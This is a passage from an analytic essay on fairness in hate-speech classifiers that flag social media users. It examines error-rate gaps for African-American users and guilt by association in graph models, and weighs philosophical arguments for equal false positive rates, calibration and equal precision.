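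As false positives among African-American users fell from 26 to 0, the number of hateful users missed rose from 0 to all 8. The model with no false positives flagged no African-American user. A program that never flagged African-American users would have classified 128 of the 136 correctly, or 94.1%, which matches that model's accuracy apart from rounding.

The journal version supports this. It repeats the totals of 136 users and eight hateful labels and the counts of 26, 13 and 0 false positives, and it confirms that the best model's only errors in this group were misses. The 2021 version states that half of the African-American users labelled hateful were in fact normal, while the 2022 version states this about half of the model's misses. Both statements are correct if the model missed all eight, because the two groups are then the same.

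After reading the users' tweets, Ahmed and colleagues judged that annotators had mistaken ordinary African-American English for hate in about four of the eight cases. The model was right to leave those four users alone. The first neural network flagged every user in the group whom annotators had labelled hateful, so it repeated their mistakes. Counting the four as innocent raises the network's false positive rate to 30 of 132, or 23%.

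The model still missed the other four. Twitter had suspended one of them, who had posted anti-LGBT hate. The other three had posted material that was offensive or hateful only by implication, so some may be borderline cases. Among the other users in the data, the model found about 78% of those labelled hateful. If it had found hateful African-Americans at the same rate, the chance of missing all four would have been about 1 in 400.

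A likely explanation is that the model learned to give low scores to users in certain neighbourhoods of the network. If most of the people around a hateful African-American user post nothing hateful, averaging their tweets with the user's own will pull the user's score down. An AUC for the African-American users would help to test this, but Ahmed and colleagues don't report one. If the hateful users in the group still scored higher than the others, a lower threshold for the group would find them; otherwise, no threshold would help.

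Most of this inequality came from bad labels or from a model that was bad at recognising hate in one group, and Chouldechova's theorem did not make it unavoidable. According to the labels, 5.9% of the African-American users and 11.1% of the others were hateful, so the odds differ by a factor of two, as in the earlier example with base rates of 1% and 2%. The neural network with network measures had nearly equal false positive rates, so the theorem requires its precision or its false negative rates to differ. Both differed by much more than a factor of two. By the same arithmetic, the model found two of the eight African-Americans labelled hateful, compared with about 69% of the others labelled hateful, and its precision was about 13% for African-Americans and 44% for the others.

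All these figures for African-Americans are based on very few people. If the best model's actual false positive rate for African-Americans were 2.3%, it would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes on 128 users. By the same standard, a model that missed eight out of eight hateful users could have an actual false negative rate as low as 69%, and one that missed four out of four could have a rate as low as 47%. Ahmed and colleagues call for a test on a larger group.

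### Guilt by association

A model that uses connections between users may flag people because of who they are connected to. Ahmed and colleagues expected GraphSAGE to be less prone to this than older methods that use only the shape of the network, because it also uses the tweets of a user's neighbours. They found that the problem remained. More than half of the users whom the best model wrongly flagged had a hateful neighbour, compared with 3% of those it correctly left alone.

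From these shares we can calculate an innocent user's risk of being flagged. The model correctly left about 3,900 users alone, roughly 120 of whom had a hateful neighbour. It wrongly flagged 492 users, at least 246 of whom had a hateful neighbour. It therefore flagged about two-thirds of the innocent users who had a hateful neighbour, but only about 6% of those who had none.

The wrongly flagged users were flagged partly because of their connections, but they also wrote more negatively and used more words from lists of hateful terms. Some probably deserved the flag, since Ahmed and colleagues read the tweets of 20 and concluded that annotators should have labelled five of them hateful. The researchers judged that others had been rude about immigrants or Muslims but had not expressed hate. Even so, an elevenfold difference in risk is hard to accept if the penalty is losing an account. The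 model would also put people who retweet hateful accounts to criticise them at risk, because it has no information about why someone retweeted a post.

Ribeiro and colleagues foresaw this objection and warned that their approach could lead to suspensions for "contextual" factors rather than for any particular post. They suggested using such models to find candidates whom people or more specialised methods would then assess. Suspension by association is already possible at Meta, where membership of a group the company has removed counts against an account.

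### Could such a model suspend accounts unaided?

The best model's precision was 46.1%, so more than half of the users it flagged had not been labelled hateful. If a quarter of those users were mislabelled, as in the sample of 20, its true precision would be nearer 59%, assuming that the flagged users who were labelled hateful really were.

On a real platform, precision would be far lower, because hateful accounts would be much rarer than in this sample. Suppose 1% of a million accounts are hateful. With a recall of 76.8% and a false positive rate of 11.1%, the model would flag 7,680 hateful accounts and 109,890 innocent ones. Its precision would be about 6.5%, so the platform would suspend about 14 innocent accounts for every hateful one.

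A higher threshold would reduce wrongful suspensions but miss more hateful users. *Closing in on online hate speech with graph machine learning* (Donnellan, 2019) describes tests on the same data by a team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. At a false positive rate of about 2%, GraphSAGE found 37.8% of the hateful users and logistic regression found 25.3%. At a base rate of 1%, those figures give precisions of about 16% and 11%. Even with GraphSAGE, the platform would miss most hateful accounts, and about five out of six suspended users would be innocent.

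Another team, StellarGraph, also got precision just below half in its published run. It trained GraphSAGE on only 15% of the labelled users and tested it on the rest. The model caught 327 hateful users, missed 136 and wrongly flagged 349 others.

The calculation probably uses too high a false positive rate, because Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately sampled people close to users of hateful terms, who are harder to tell from hateful users than random members of the public. The rate across a whole platform might be well below 11.1%, but to reach 90% precision at the same recall, it would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly 130 times lower. Newer language models could also represent the tweets much better than the word averages used here, though nobody has shown an improvement of that size on these data. Platforms could reasonably use a model like this to choose accounts for human review,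 provided that the reviewers could handle many false alarms.

### Studies since 2022

Researchers have continued to work on detecting hateful users, but later studies that repeat the comparison between social groups are hard to find. In *Social Hatred*, Marzea, Israeli and Tsur (2025) combined users' posts, activity and connections on Twitter, Gab and Parler. They found that analysing users' texts in their social context improved detection on all three platforms. Their main results include precision, recall and F1 for each platform, but no error rates by social group. A version that used only the network marked most of a hateful user's neighbours as hateful. Marzea and colleagues recommend using hate-detection systems to complement human judgement.

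Other studies use information about users for slightly different purposes. *A Unified Multi-Task Learning Architecture for Hate Detection Leveraging User-Based Information* (2024) uses a user's earlier tweets to help judge a new one, on the theory that people who have posted hate may do so again. *IMMENSE* (Benedetti, Pellicani and colleagues, 2025) classifies users as risky partly by their place in the network. Both methods could make a classifier more accurate overall but less fair to some groups, so an overall score wouldn't answer Ahmed and colleagues' question about fairness.

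*Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* (2023) uses a simpler method. It runs three existing detectors on each post and puts users in the most hateful category if they have five or more posts that were each flagged as hateful by at least one detector. Like a strike system, this can magnify small differences between groups in the error rate per post.

The technical means for a better test exist. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) compares several methods for making graph neural networks treat groups more equally when predicting people's occupations, with nationality or gender as the protected trait. To test these methods on hateful users, researchers would need many more labelled accounts from each group than the 136 in Ahmed and colleagues' study, and especially more hateful accounts than its eight. If 1% of a group's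 accounts are hateful, finding 200 of them in a random sample would mean labelling about 20,000 accounts from that group alone. A large platform could do that more easily than a university team.

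## What speaks for equal false positive rates, and what against?

Ahmed and colleagues worry about wrongly flagging minorities, which is a reason to require equal false positive rates. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about this criterion since the COMPAS dispute, and some think it has nothing to do with fairness.

### The case for protecting the innocent

An innocent user who is suspended loses the account despite obeying the rules, whereas a user who posts hate could have kept it by obeying them. The innocent user also loses contact with friends, followers and perhaps customers, as well as a place to complain publicly about the suspension.

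Wrongful suspensions can do the most harm to the people whom rules against hate are meant to protect. Gay users who reclaim slurs and black users who write in African-American English are also frequent targets of hate, so a bad classifier can suspend them while leaving their abusers online.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2019), in *Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions*, offer a principle that would explain what is wrong with this. The principle is that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal treatment should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their socially salient but morally arbitrary traits. On a platform, the feature that justifies suspension is having broken the rules badly enough. Innocent users are all equal in that respect, so their chances of suspension should not depend on their group.

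Applied to hateful users, the same principle seems to require equal false negative rates too. A defender of equal false positive rates therefore needs another reason to prioritize innocent users. One reason is that the rules prescribe suspension for hateful users, so a suspended one has only a weak complaint if similar users escape. An innocent user can object to the suspension itself as well as to the unequal risk.

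### What the gap costs innocent users

Chouldechova calculated how a gap in false positive rates turns into a gap in punishment. Suppose that everyone above the threshold receives a heavy penalty, *t*max, and everyone else a light one, *t*min. (One formula in her paper prints the two the wrong way round, but the proof has them right.) An innocent person receives the heavy penalty with a probability equal to the group's false positive rate, so the average penalty for innocent people in the group is

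*t*min + (*t*max − *t*min) × FPR

Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

gap in average penalty = (*t*max − *t*min) × gap in false positive rates

If the light penalty is no penalty, the ratio of the two groups' false positive rates equals the ratio of their innocent members' chances of being punished.

In the earlier example with base rates of 1% and 2%, the false positive rates were 0.067% and 0.136%. If the penalty is a 30-day ban, innocent users lose an average of 29 minutes in the first group and 59 minutes in the second. These averages are small because few innocent users are suspended, but about 667 people in the first group and 1,333 in the second each lose the full 30 days.

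Chouldechova also simulated sentences for the Broward County defendants, using penalty ranges from Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines. One policy gave each defendant either the minimum or the maximum, and the other raised the sentence in steps with the COMPAS score. Under both, black defendants who did not reoffend received longer average sentences than white ones, except for the most serious charges, where there were too few cases to tell. Facebook's sequence of warnings, restrictions and bans resembles the stepped policy. It may reduce the harm to each wrongly penalised user, but the simulation gives no reason to expect it to remove the gap between groups.

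The formula assumes that a penalty is equally bad for everyone. If a wrongful suspension does twice as much harm in one group, perhaps because its members depend on their accounts for work, that group will face twice the expected harm even when false positive rates are equal. The calculation also cannot show that an unequal burden is unfair. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

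### Unequal errors as a warning

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to supply the missing moral argument. She starts from the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Any standard of proof balances these two kinds of error. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find against him in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful order to pay damages.

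Suppose courts applied the criminal standard of proof to white defendants and the lower civil standard to black ones. This would plainly be discrimination, and it would tend to produce more wrongful convictions per wrongful acquittal among black defendants. Hellman therefore proposes comparing groups by the ratio of their false positive rate to their false negative rate, which she calls error ratio parity.

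Her measure and equal false positive rates can give different results. A group with a false positive rate of 0.05% and a false negative rate of 20% has the same ratio as a group with rates of 0.1% and 40%, though its innocent users face half the risk of suspension. If a platform equalised false positive rates in the earlier example by letting the false negative rate in the 2% group rise from 40% to 70%, the two groups' ratios would differ by a factor of about 1.8. A platform that adopted her argument would have to monitor both kinds of error.

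Hellman concedes that the ratio can differ even when the standard of proof is the same. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, nearly all would be innocent, and the ratio of guilty people released to innocent people convicted would be quite different from the ratio among well-chosen suspects. Unequal ratios are therefore not unfair in themselves. She argues that they are still a reason to spend more on checking the data, particularly when they disadvantage a group that has already suffered discrimination.

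Unequal false positive rates are also a reason to ask whether relying on accurate data would perpetuate a past injustice. Hellman gives the example of a parole board that keeps prisoners in jail because they were abused as children, which does make them more likely to reoffend. A platform might do something similar if users in one group broke its rules more often partly because others had harassed them and the platform had failed to act.

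Her advice to check the data suits hate classifiers well, but the data should be checked even when no gap appears, because annotators' mistakes can also hide one.

A platform might answer that the groups with the most wrongful suspensions also gain the most from the removal of hate. The legal scholar Aziz Huq makes a similar proposal for criminal justice. He would judge an algorithm by whether it does a minority as a whole more good than harm. Hellman replies with an invented exam that gives a C to 22 of the 38 men who deserve an A, but to only 6 of the 66 women who do. Men who never took the exam gain because they face less competition for jobs, but that hardly makes the exam fair to the 22. Benefits to other members of a group can be relevant to how strictly a platform should enforce its rules, but they don't resolve the complaint of a member it wrongly suspended.

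### Does the rate describe anyone's risk?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects the criterion altogether. He imagines a teacher grading two classes of 30 students. In the first class, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 a B; in the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class and 20 in the second, and 80% of the Bs in each class are correct. Two students in the first class and four in the second therefore get a B when they deserved an A. They make up 10% of the students who deserved an A in the first class and 40% in the second.

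One of the four, Filbert, complains that his class made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long thinks he is mistaken, because the teacher would have given the same paper the same grade in the other class, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in it. Long argues that a group's members can complain that a procedure is unfair to their group only if they have reason to prefer belonging to another, and that the procedure is unfair to the group only if they have such a complaint.

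The numbers in the example need a small correction. A B is equally reliable in both classes, but an A is not, since 10% of the As in the first class and 40% of those in the second should have been Bs. Suppose instead that 12 papers in the first class and 18 in the second deserve a B, and that the teacher gives the same grades as before. Both grades are then right 80% of the time in each class. The argument still holds, because 11% of the papers that deserve an A in the first class (2 of 18) get a B, compared with 33% in the second (4 of 12).

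How well the argument applies to a platform depends on what we assume would change if a user had belonged to another group. If they would have written the same posts, a classifier that doesn't know their group would have given them the same scores. But they might have expressed the same thoughts in different words, and Törnberg's matched sentences showed that African-American English alone can raise a toxicity rating. Someone who writes in that dialect therefore has a reason to prefer the treatment that other users get.

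Long could accept this and call it miscalibration, because the score would overstate the probability of hate for that dialect. He already considers miscalibration unfair and allows that unequal false positive rates can be a symptom of it. On this reading, the unequal rates are useful evidence of unfairness, but the miscalibration is what makes the score unfair.

Defenders of equal error rates can also dispute how Long measures risk. He puts Filbert's risk at 20%, the chance that any given B is wrong. The corresponding figure for a platform is one minus its precision, the share of suspensions that are mistaken. But an innocent user cares about the chance of being suspended despite having broken no rule. That chance makes sense here because a user has already either broken the rules or not, whereas whether a defendant will reoffend is still open.

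For a user who posts nothing hateful and knows only their group, the estimated risk of suspension would be the group's false positive rate. In practice the user knows more, and the classifier uses more information too. Someone who posts only recipes has almost no chance of being suspended, while someone who argues about immigration every day may face a considerable risk. The group's rate is an average of these risks and may not be close to any one person's.

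The remaining dispute is partly about misleading evidence. Some accepted risk factors for reoffending largely measure a person's economic opportunities, so a poor defendant who would never reoffend can look more dangerous than a rich one. A user who quotes the abuse she receives also gives a classifier evidence against her, and members of frequently abused groups have more abuse to quote. The classifier may weigh all its evidence correctly and still expose innocent members of one group to a higher risk of suspension. Defenders of equal error rates think this makes the procedure itself unfair. Long holds that a procedure treats people fairly if it estimates everyone's probability correctly and weighs the errors properly, even if injustice lies behind the evidence.

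Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, objects that Long's argument proves too much. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee judges 90% of qualified and 90% of unqualified applicants correctly, whatever their sex. Its error rates are therefore equal, but 84% of the men it approves are qualified, compared with 27% of the women. An unqualified man who objects to this difference would have had the same 10% chance of approval as a woman, so he has no reason to wish he were one. By Long's reasoning, then, unequal precision isn't unfair either.

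This refutes anyone who uses the argument to reject equal false positive rates while insisting on equal precision. It does not show that unequal false positive rates are unfair. Lippert-Rasmussen himself concludes only that fairness can sometimes favour equalising them, and says that other concerns, such as preventing crime, may outweigh this.

### Different standards for equally suspicious accounts

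Long thinks equal false positive rates seem so attractive because they resemble a fair lottery. Suppose we know that 50 men and 100 women are all fit to go on a caving trip, but there is room for only 120 of them. A fair lottery gives each person a one in five chance of missing out, and it would be unjust to give men a higher chance. A platform, however, doesn't know which accounts are innocent, only how likely each one is to be hateful. To make the false positive rates equal, it usually has to change its threshold for one group. It would then suspend one account and spare another that was just as likely to be hateful, solely because the holders belonged to different groups.

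Long overstates the case in saying that this is always necessary when a score is calibrated and base rates differ, because a calibrated score can be designed to give equal error rates at a single threshold, as the earlier example with two groups showed. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, identified a common situation in which Long is right. In this situation, a higher score means a higher probability of hate, each score means the same in both groups, and one group becomes steadily more common relative to the other as scores rise. The group with the higher base rate then has the higher false positive rate at every threshold that flags some but not all accounts.

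Camp found that COMPAS scores fit this pattern approximately, and he cites evidence of it in lending, police searches and law school admissions. A platform could easily check whether its own scores do. He also proved that the gap in error rates has a minimum size, but this bound is of little use when hate is rare. With base rates of 1% and 2%, either one false negative rate must be at least twice the other or the false positive rates must differ by at least 1%, a difference a platform would hardly notice.

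The criterion has even odder implications when a positive result is a benefit. Long imagines a programme that gives money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. To equalise false positive rates, the programme would have to require a higher risk score from black defendants than from white ones before paying them. Castro, in *Just Machines*, describes a programme that offers free anger management counselling to defendants likely to commit violence. Among peaceful defendants, it mistakenly makes the offer to more men than women, but it is hard to see how this wrongs the men, since they can decline.

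Nobody can decline a suspension, so a platform can avoid these cases by applying the criterion only to harms. This restriction doesn't resolve Filbert's case, because a B harms him. But it fits the original reason for caring about false positives, which was that they harm innocent people.

### Accounts that were never at risk

A false positive rate is calculated over all innocent accounts, including those so far below the threshold that no plausible change in the classifier would affect them. Two groups can therefore be held to the same standard at the threshold and still have different false positive rates, because one has a larger share of people who were never at risk of suspension. Statisticians call this distortion infra-marginality.

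Camp imagines a county like Broward in which the police also arrest many more black residents for minor offences. Adding these low-risk defendants makes the false positive rates for black and white defendants roughly equal. COMPAS then appears fairer, even though the county has treated its black residents worse.

ProPublica found that 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated high-risk. If the police had arrested about 1,640 more black people who scored low and did not reoffend, the false positive rate for black defendants would have fallen to 23.5%, the rate for white defendants, but the same 805 people would still have been wrongly rated high-risk.

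A platform can produce the same effect without arrests, because many of its accounts are unused. Suppose the 2% group in the earlier example also includes another million dormant accounts, all innocent and unflagged.

| | 1% group | 2% group | 2% group with dormant accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Hateful accounts | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Innocent accounts | 990,000 | 980,000 | 1,980,000 |
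| Innocent accounts flagged | 667 | 1,333 | 1,333 |
| False positive rate | 0.067% | 0.136% | 0.067% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The false positive rates are now equal, but the platform wrongly suspends exactly as many people as before, and no user is any safer. Precision and the false negative rate haven't changed, because neither is calculated from innocent accounts that the classifier leaves alone. The dormant accounts have also halved the group's base rate to 1%, so Chouldechova's theorem no longer requires any of these three measures to differ between the groups.

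### Which accounts should a platform count?

The obvious remedy is to count only accounts that posted during the period, since the others had almost no chance of being suspended for hate. In the table, this restores the gap, but it could also remove one. Suppose half of the accounts in the 1% group were innocent and dormant. The group would then have 490,000 innocent active accounts, and 667 wrongful flags among them would be a rate of 0.136%, the same as in the 2% group, so active innocent users in both groups would have faced the same risk all along.

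Someone who posts 30 times a day is still far more exposed to mistakes than someone who posts once in three months, especially under a strike system, where mistakes add up. A platform should therefore also compare false positive rates among users who post about equally often. If the gap between groups disappears in this comparison, the one group's higher risk comes from how much its members write, and a strike limit that took volume into account might help. If the gap remains, the software is probably making more mistakes per post with one group, or spreading them differently among its users.

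Counting only accounts that other users had reported would be worse. Malicious reports against a group would bring many innocent accounts into the comparison, and this harassment would lower the group's false positive rate, much as the rate fell in Camp's county. The best way to define the population is by users' own behavior rather than by how other people or the platform treated them.

A platform can also match accounts too closely. If it compared only accounts with identical scores, it would find a false positive rate of 100% in both groups above the threshold and 0% in both groups below it. Any classifier with one threshold would pass that test, even if it scored a whole dialect too high. The comparison has to be broad enough for differences in scores to show up, so some dilution by low-risk accounts is unavoidable. A platform should publish its definition of an active account along with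 the rate, and preferably the results under one or two other definitions.

### Equal rates at the wrong price

Even with a sensible population, a platform can equalize false positive rates by wrongly suspending more users in one group, without helping innocent users in the other. Castro imagines a bail system that equalizes the rates for men and women by applying a harsher standard to women, who commit less violence. More harmless women go to jail, and no man is better off. In the earlier example, raising the 1% group's false positive rate to 0.136% would wrongly suspend about 680 more users. The harsher threshold might catch some more hateful accounts, but innocent users in the 2% group would be as likely to be suspended as before.

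A platform can also equalize false positive rates while hardly looking for hate in one of the groups. Suppose it stopped classifying accounts in the 2% group and suspended 673 of that group's million accounts at random. The expected false positive rate would be 0.067%, the same as in the 1% group, but only about 13 of the suspended accounts would be hateful. The one-sided version of the criterion that Ahmed and colleagues used is even easier to satisfy. A model can satisfy it by never flagging the protected group, as their best model did.

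A defender of equal false positive rates can reply that equality is one aim among several, and that a platform should close a gap by lowering the higher rate and report how many hateful accounts it misses as a result. This seems right, but it relies on a different principle, that wrongful suspensions are bad and there should be fewer of them. Hellman's own remedies follow that principle. She recommends making the algorithm more accurate, which reduces errors in every group, and making each error less harmful. A platform could do the second by shortening suspensions or offering a quick appeal to a person.

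### What a gap can establish

Fleisher argues in *Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that meeting or violating a statistical criterion is evidence of fairness or unfairness, but that such criteria are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. This view suits equal false positive rates well. If the labels are reliable and the population consists of users who could realistically have lost their accounts, a gap in these rates establishes that innocent members of one group are suspended at a higher rate, but not why.

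To find out why false positive rates differ between groups, someone has to read the wrongly flagged accounts. If many of them use a dialect or a reclaimed slur, the platform should correct the labels and retrain the classifier. If most belong to users who stay just inside the rules, and the classifier errs as often on similar accounts from other groups, the gap is much weaker evidence of unfairness. Equal rates need a similar check, because faulty labels or dormant accounts can produce them.

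Even on Long's view, a gap in false positive rates may sometimes justify a higher threshold for one group. He accepts different thresholds when mistakes harm one group more than another, and he notes that the harm of each mistake may grow with the false positive rate. When many innocent members of a community lose their accounts, those who remain lose contacts too, and may stop using the platform to organise or find help.

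Suppose a platform considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a miss, so it suspends an account only when the probability that the account is hateful reaches a threshold of 0.9. If a wrongful suspension did twice as much harm in one group as in the other, and a miss did the same harm in both, the threshold for that group would rise to 18/19, or about 0.95. The argument for this higher threshold depends on evidence about how suspensions affect people, and it would apply equally if the two groups had the same base rate.

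## What speaks for calibration or equal precision, and what against?

Long wants a platform to demand equally strong evidence against every user it suspends, unless mistakes harm one group more than another. Calibration and equal precision both seem to capture this idea, but a platform can achieve either without the other. Calibration means that a given score is equally strong evidence in every group, while equal precision means that suspended users in every group are equally likely to have deserved suspension. Some writers treat the two as one criterion, and some well-known arguments about "calibration" are actually about precision.

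### The same score, the same evidence

Suppose that among accounts that score 0.8, 90% are hateful in one group but only 70% in another. A reviewer who trusts the score will be too harsh on the second group. A reviewer who knows about the gap has a reason to look up each user's group and discount the score accordingly. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives both points as reasons to care about calibration. If the score is calibrated, the reviewer can read it the same way for everyone.

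Facebook researchers Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) make a similar case from a platform's point of view in *Fairness On The Ground*. They imagine a system that removes bullying posts, in which one group's posts are bullying more often than another's. If wrongful removals are equally harmful in both groups, and misses are too, the platform does the least total harm by removing posts above the same probability of bullying in both. To check whether a system does this, they estimate how likely posts at the threshold are to be bullying in each group. A platform that suspends accounts could do the same, and would need calibration only near its threshold. If that threshold is well above 0.2, the same accounts are suspended whether 10% or 30% of those scoring 0.2 are hateful.

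Their argument against equal error rates uses an invented cancer test. A missed cancer counts as four times as bad as needless chemotherapy, so doctors should treat anyone whose risk is above 20%. This rule misses 22% of the cancers in women and 43% of those in men. To catch more of the men's cancers, the doctors could also treat the 12 men whose risk is about one in six. They would treat two more cancers but give ten men needless chemotherapy. Men as a group would be worse off, because two missed cancers count as only eight needless treatments.

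The example is less convincing for suspensions. A patient bears both kinds of mistake, whereas a wrongly suspended user and the target of a missed hateful account are usually different people. Raising the threshold for one group would therefore help its innocent members but harm the people its hateful members attack. Bakalar and colleagues recognise this conflict between those who post and those who read, and leave each platform to decide how to weigh their interests. Once it has decided, a common threshold minimises the total harm, but that doesn't show that the harm is fairly distributed.

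### What equal precision secures

Equal precision matters most after a suspension. If 90% of suspended users in every group broke the rules, an appeals team has no reason to take one group's appeals more seriously than another's, and other users have no reason to treat a suspension as stronger evidence of rule-breaking in one group than in another.

Equal precision does not guarantee the same standard of evidence for both groups. Suppose a platform suspends 100 accounts in each of two groups and its scores are calibrated. In group A, all 100 accounts score 0.80. In group B, 50 score 0.98 and 50 score 0.62. In both groups, 80 of the 100 are hateful, so precision is equal. But the platform has suspended accounts in B that scored 0.62, and it may have spared accounts in A that scored 0.70.

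Precision can also be equal across groups but low. If 30 of the 100 accounts suspended in one group are hateful, and 60 of the 200 in the other, then 70% of the suspended users in each group are innocent. As with false positive rates, a platform can even equalize precision by wrongly suspending more people in one group without helping anyone in the other. Calibration gives some protection if each score matches the actual share of hateful accounts, because precision then can't fall below the suspension threshold, as Reich and Vijaykumar showed.

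Innocent users in the group with the higher base rate can also object to equal precision. If false negative rates are equal too, these users are more likely to lose their accounts than innocent users in the other group, about twice as likely in the earlier example with base rates of 1% and 2%.

A defender of equal precision can reply that these users aren't suffering for other people's hate if the classifier flagged each of them for their own posts. This reply is reasonable when the score depends only on what a user wrote. It fails when the score also depends on the user's group or on something that reveals it, such as the people the user is connected to, because one member's hate can then raise another member's score.

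### People with coins, sorted into rooms

The most influential argument for calibration over its rivals is a thought experiment in Hedden's (2021) *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm must predict whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

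The table gives Hedden's numbers, on the assumption that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12, or 75% | 6 of 10, or 60% |
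| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The algorithm makes mistakes, but nobody could expect to predict better. It also seems perfectly fair, since its predictions depend only on the coin, not on the room. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, even though the base rates are equal. If a fair procedure can violate a criterion, fairness doesn't require that criterion. This argument excludes every criterion except calibration, which the algorithm satisfies because the labels are accurate in both rooms.

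Equal precision fails along with equal error rates in Hedden's argument, so nobody can use the argument to defend it. The argument doesn't prove that fairness requires calibration, either. Hedden claims only that it may, and for a separate reason: if a score corresponded to different probabilities in different groups, acting on it would seem to treat people differently because of their group. He also accepts that violations of the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness.

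Hedden also limits his claim to predictions. A fair prediction can be used in an unjust decision, and the remedy may then be to change the decision, for example by using different thresholds for different groups. *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* makes the same distinction, between systematic errors about a group and an unjust distribution of goods. Suspending an account is a decision, so a platform that accepts Hedden's view of scores would still have to determine who should bear the mistakes.

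The algorithm makes its prediction before the coins are tossed, whereas an account already is or isn't hateful. Hedden anticipates this difference with a version that covers any kind of behaviour and any calibrated algorithm. If people are sorted at random into two rooms, he suggests, the error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody is wronged because of their room. This version works just as well for past conduct.

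The claim that nobody could do better does not carry over from coins to accounts. A coin's label gives all the information anyone can have before the toss, but a platform that gives an account a score of 0.6 can usually learn more by reading further posts or asking someone who knows the dialect. If one group's scores cluster around 0.6 because the classifier handles that group's language poorly, its members can object that the platform should have looked harder, an objection that people in room B cannot make.

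### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's conclusion about coins but deny that we can learn much from it about most real classifiers. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but COMPAS has to predict what a defendant will do from what other defendants did, because a court can't release the same person over and over.

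They think this difference matters morally because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. A car insurer could base a driver's premium on her own driving record or on the accidents of other people her age. The second method seems to hold her responsible for what others did. Some legal scholars object to purely statistical evidence in court for a similar reason.

This claim can be outweighed, for example when little is known about the person or when the prediction prevents serious harm. But Viganò and colleagues argue that fairness may then require the mistakes to burden different groups proportionately, and that a criterion such as equal error rates might express this requirement. They don't claim to know which criterion does, because they aim only to show that Hedden hasn't ruled out this possibility.

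Hedden's version with random rooms is a partial answer, since it allows any algorithm, including one that learned from data about other people. It remains disputed whether we can learn anything from random rooms about groups with a history of mistreatment. Hedden concedes that race and gender affect people's lives in ways that room membership does not, but he thinks a single fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary. Viganò and colleagues reply that a criterion might be unnecessary in general and still be necessary for predictions based on data about other people.

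A hate classifier also learns from other people's accounts, but it applies what it has learned to posts the user wrote. A human moderator does much the same, because recognising a slur requires knowing how other people use the word. Schauer, a critic whom Viganò and colleagues cite, argues more generally that even individual evidence depends on generalisations. The complaint that people are not treated as individuals is therefore weaker against a system that classifies their posts than against one that predicts future crimes.

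The objection is much stronger against a model that uses social connections, like the one that flagged about two-thirds of innocent users with a hateful neighbour. A platform using such a model can't claim to lack information about individual users, since it has their own posts.

### Who is worse off?

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2021) ask whether violating a criterion leaves one group worse off, and they reach opposite answers in two cases.

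In one example, Ann and Bob use a service that scores films by how likely they are to enjoy them. An enjoyable film is worth +1 to them, a bad one −1 and not watching 0, so each should watch a film whenever the chance of enjoyment is above 50%. Ann's scores are accurate, but Bob's are not, so he watches some films he should have skipped and misses some he would have liked. If the service gives women accurate scores like Ann's and men inaccurate ones like Bob's, it discriminates against men.

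Equal error rates would not necessarily help. Suppose the service wrongly recommends films to men and women equally often, but men have a 10% chance of liking those films and women a 40% chance. Each bad recommendation then leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

In the other case, a judge decides which prisoners to release, and the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If error rates are equal, men and women who would not reoffend suffer this harm equally often. Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge doesn't discriminate, even though a high-risk rating is more reliable for one sex than the other.

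They call this a violation of calibration, but they are treating "high risk" and "low risk" as a score with only two values. The verdicts differ in reliability, including precision, but the detailed score behind them could be perfectly calibrated. So the judge's case counts against requiring equal precision, but not against requiring calibration of the underlying score. The same is true of Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee. He concludes that calibration isn't necessary for fairness, but his example is about yes-or-no decisions with unequal precision.

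A suspension is more like the judge's decision than the film service's, because the user never sees the score and only the verdict harms them. The verdict is about the past, but this makes no difference because a wrongful suspension still harms an innocent user.

The argument for equal false positive rates is stronger when hate is rare. If 20% of one group of prisoners and 50% of another would reoffend, a judge with a 10% false positive rate for both wrongly detains 8% of everyone in the first group and 5% of everyone in the second, so the harm is unequal. If only 1% of accounts in one group and 2% in another are hateful, nearly all users are innocent, so a platform with equal false positive rates also wrongly suspends almost the same share of each group.

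### Calibrated scores that hide discrimination

A calibrated score can still discriminate if it leaves out relevant information. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to black applicants. It bases its risk estimates only on postal area and ignores everything that would identify the good borrowers in black neighbourhoods. The score can still be calibrated, because the estimates can be right on average.

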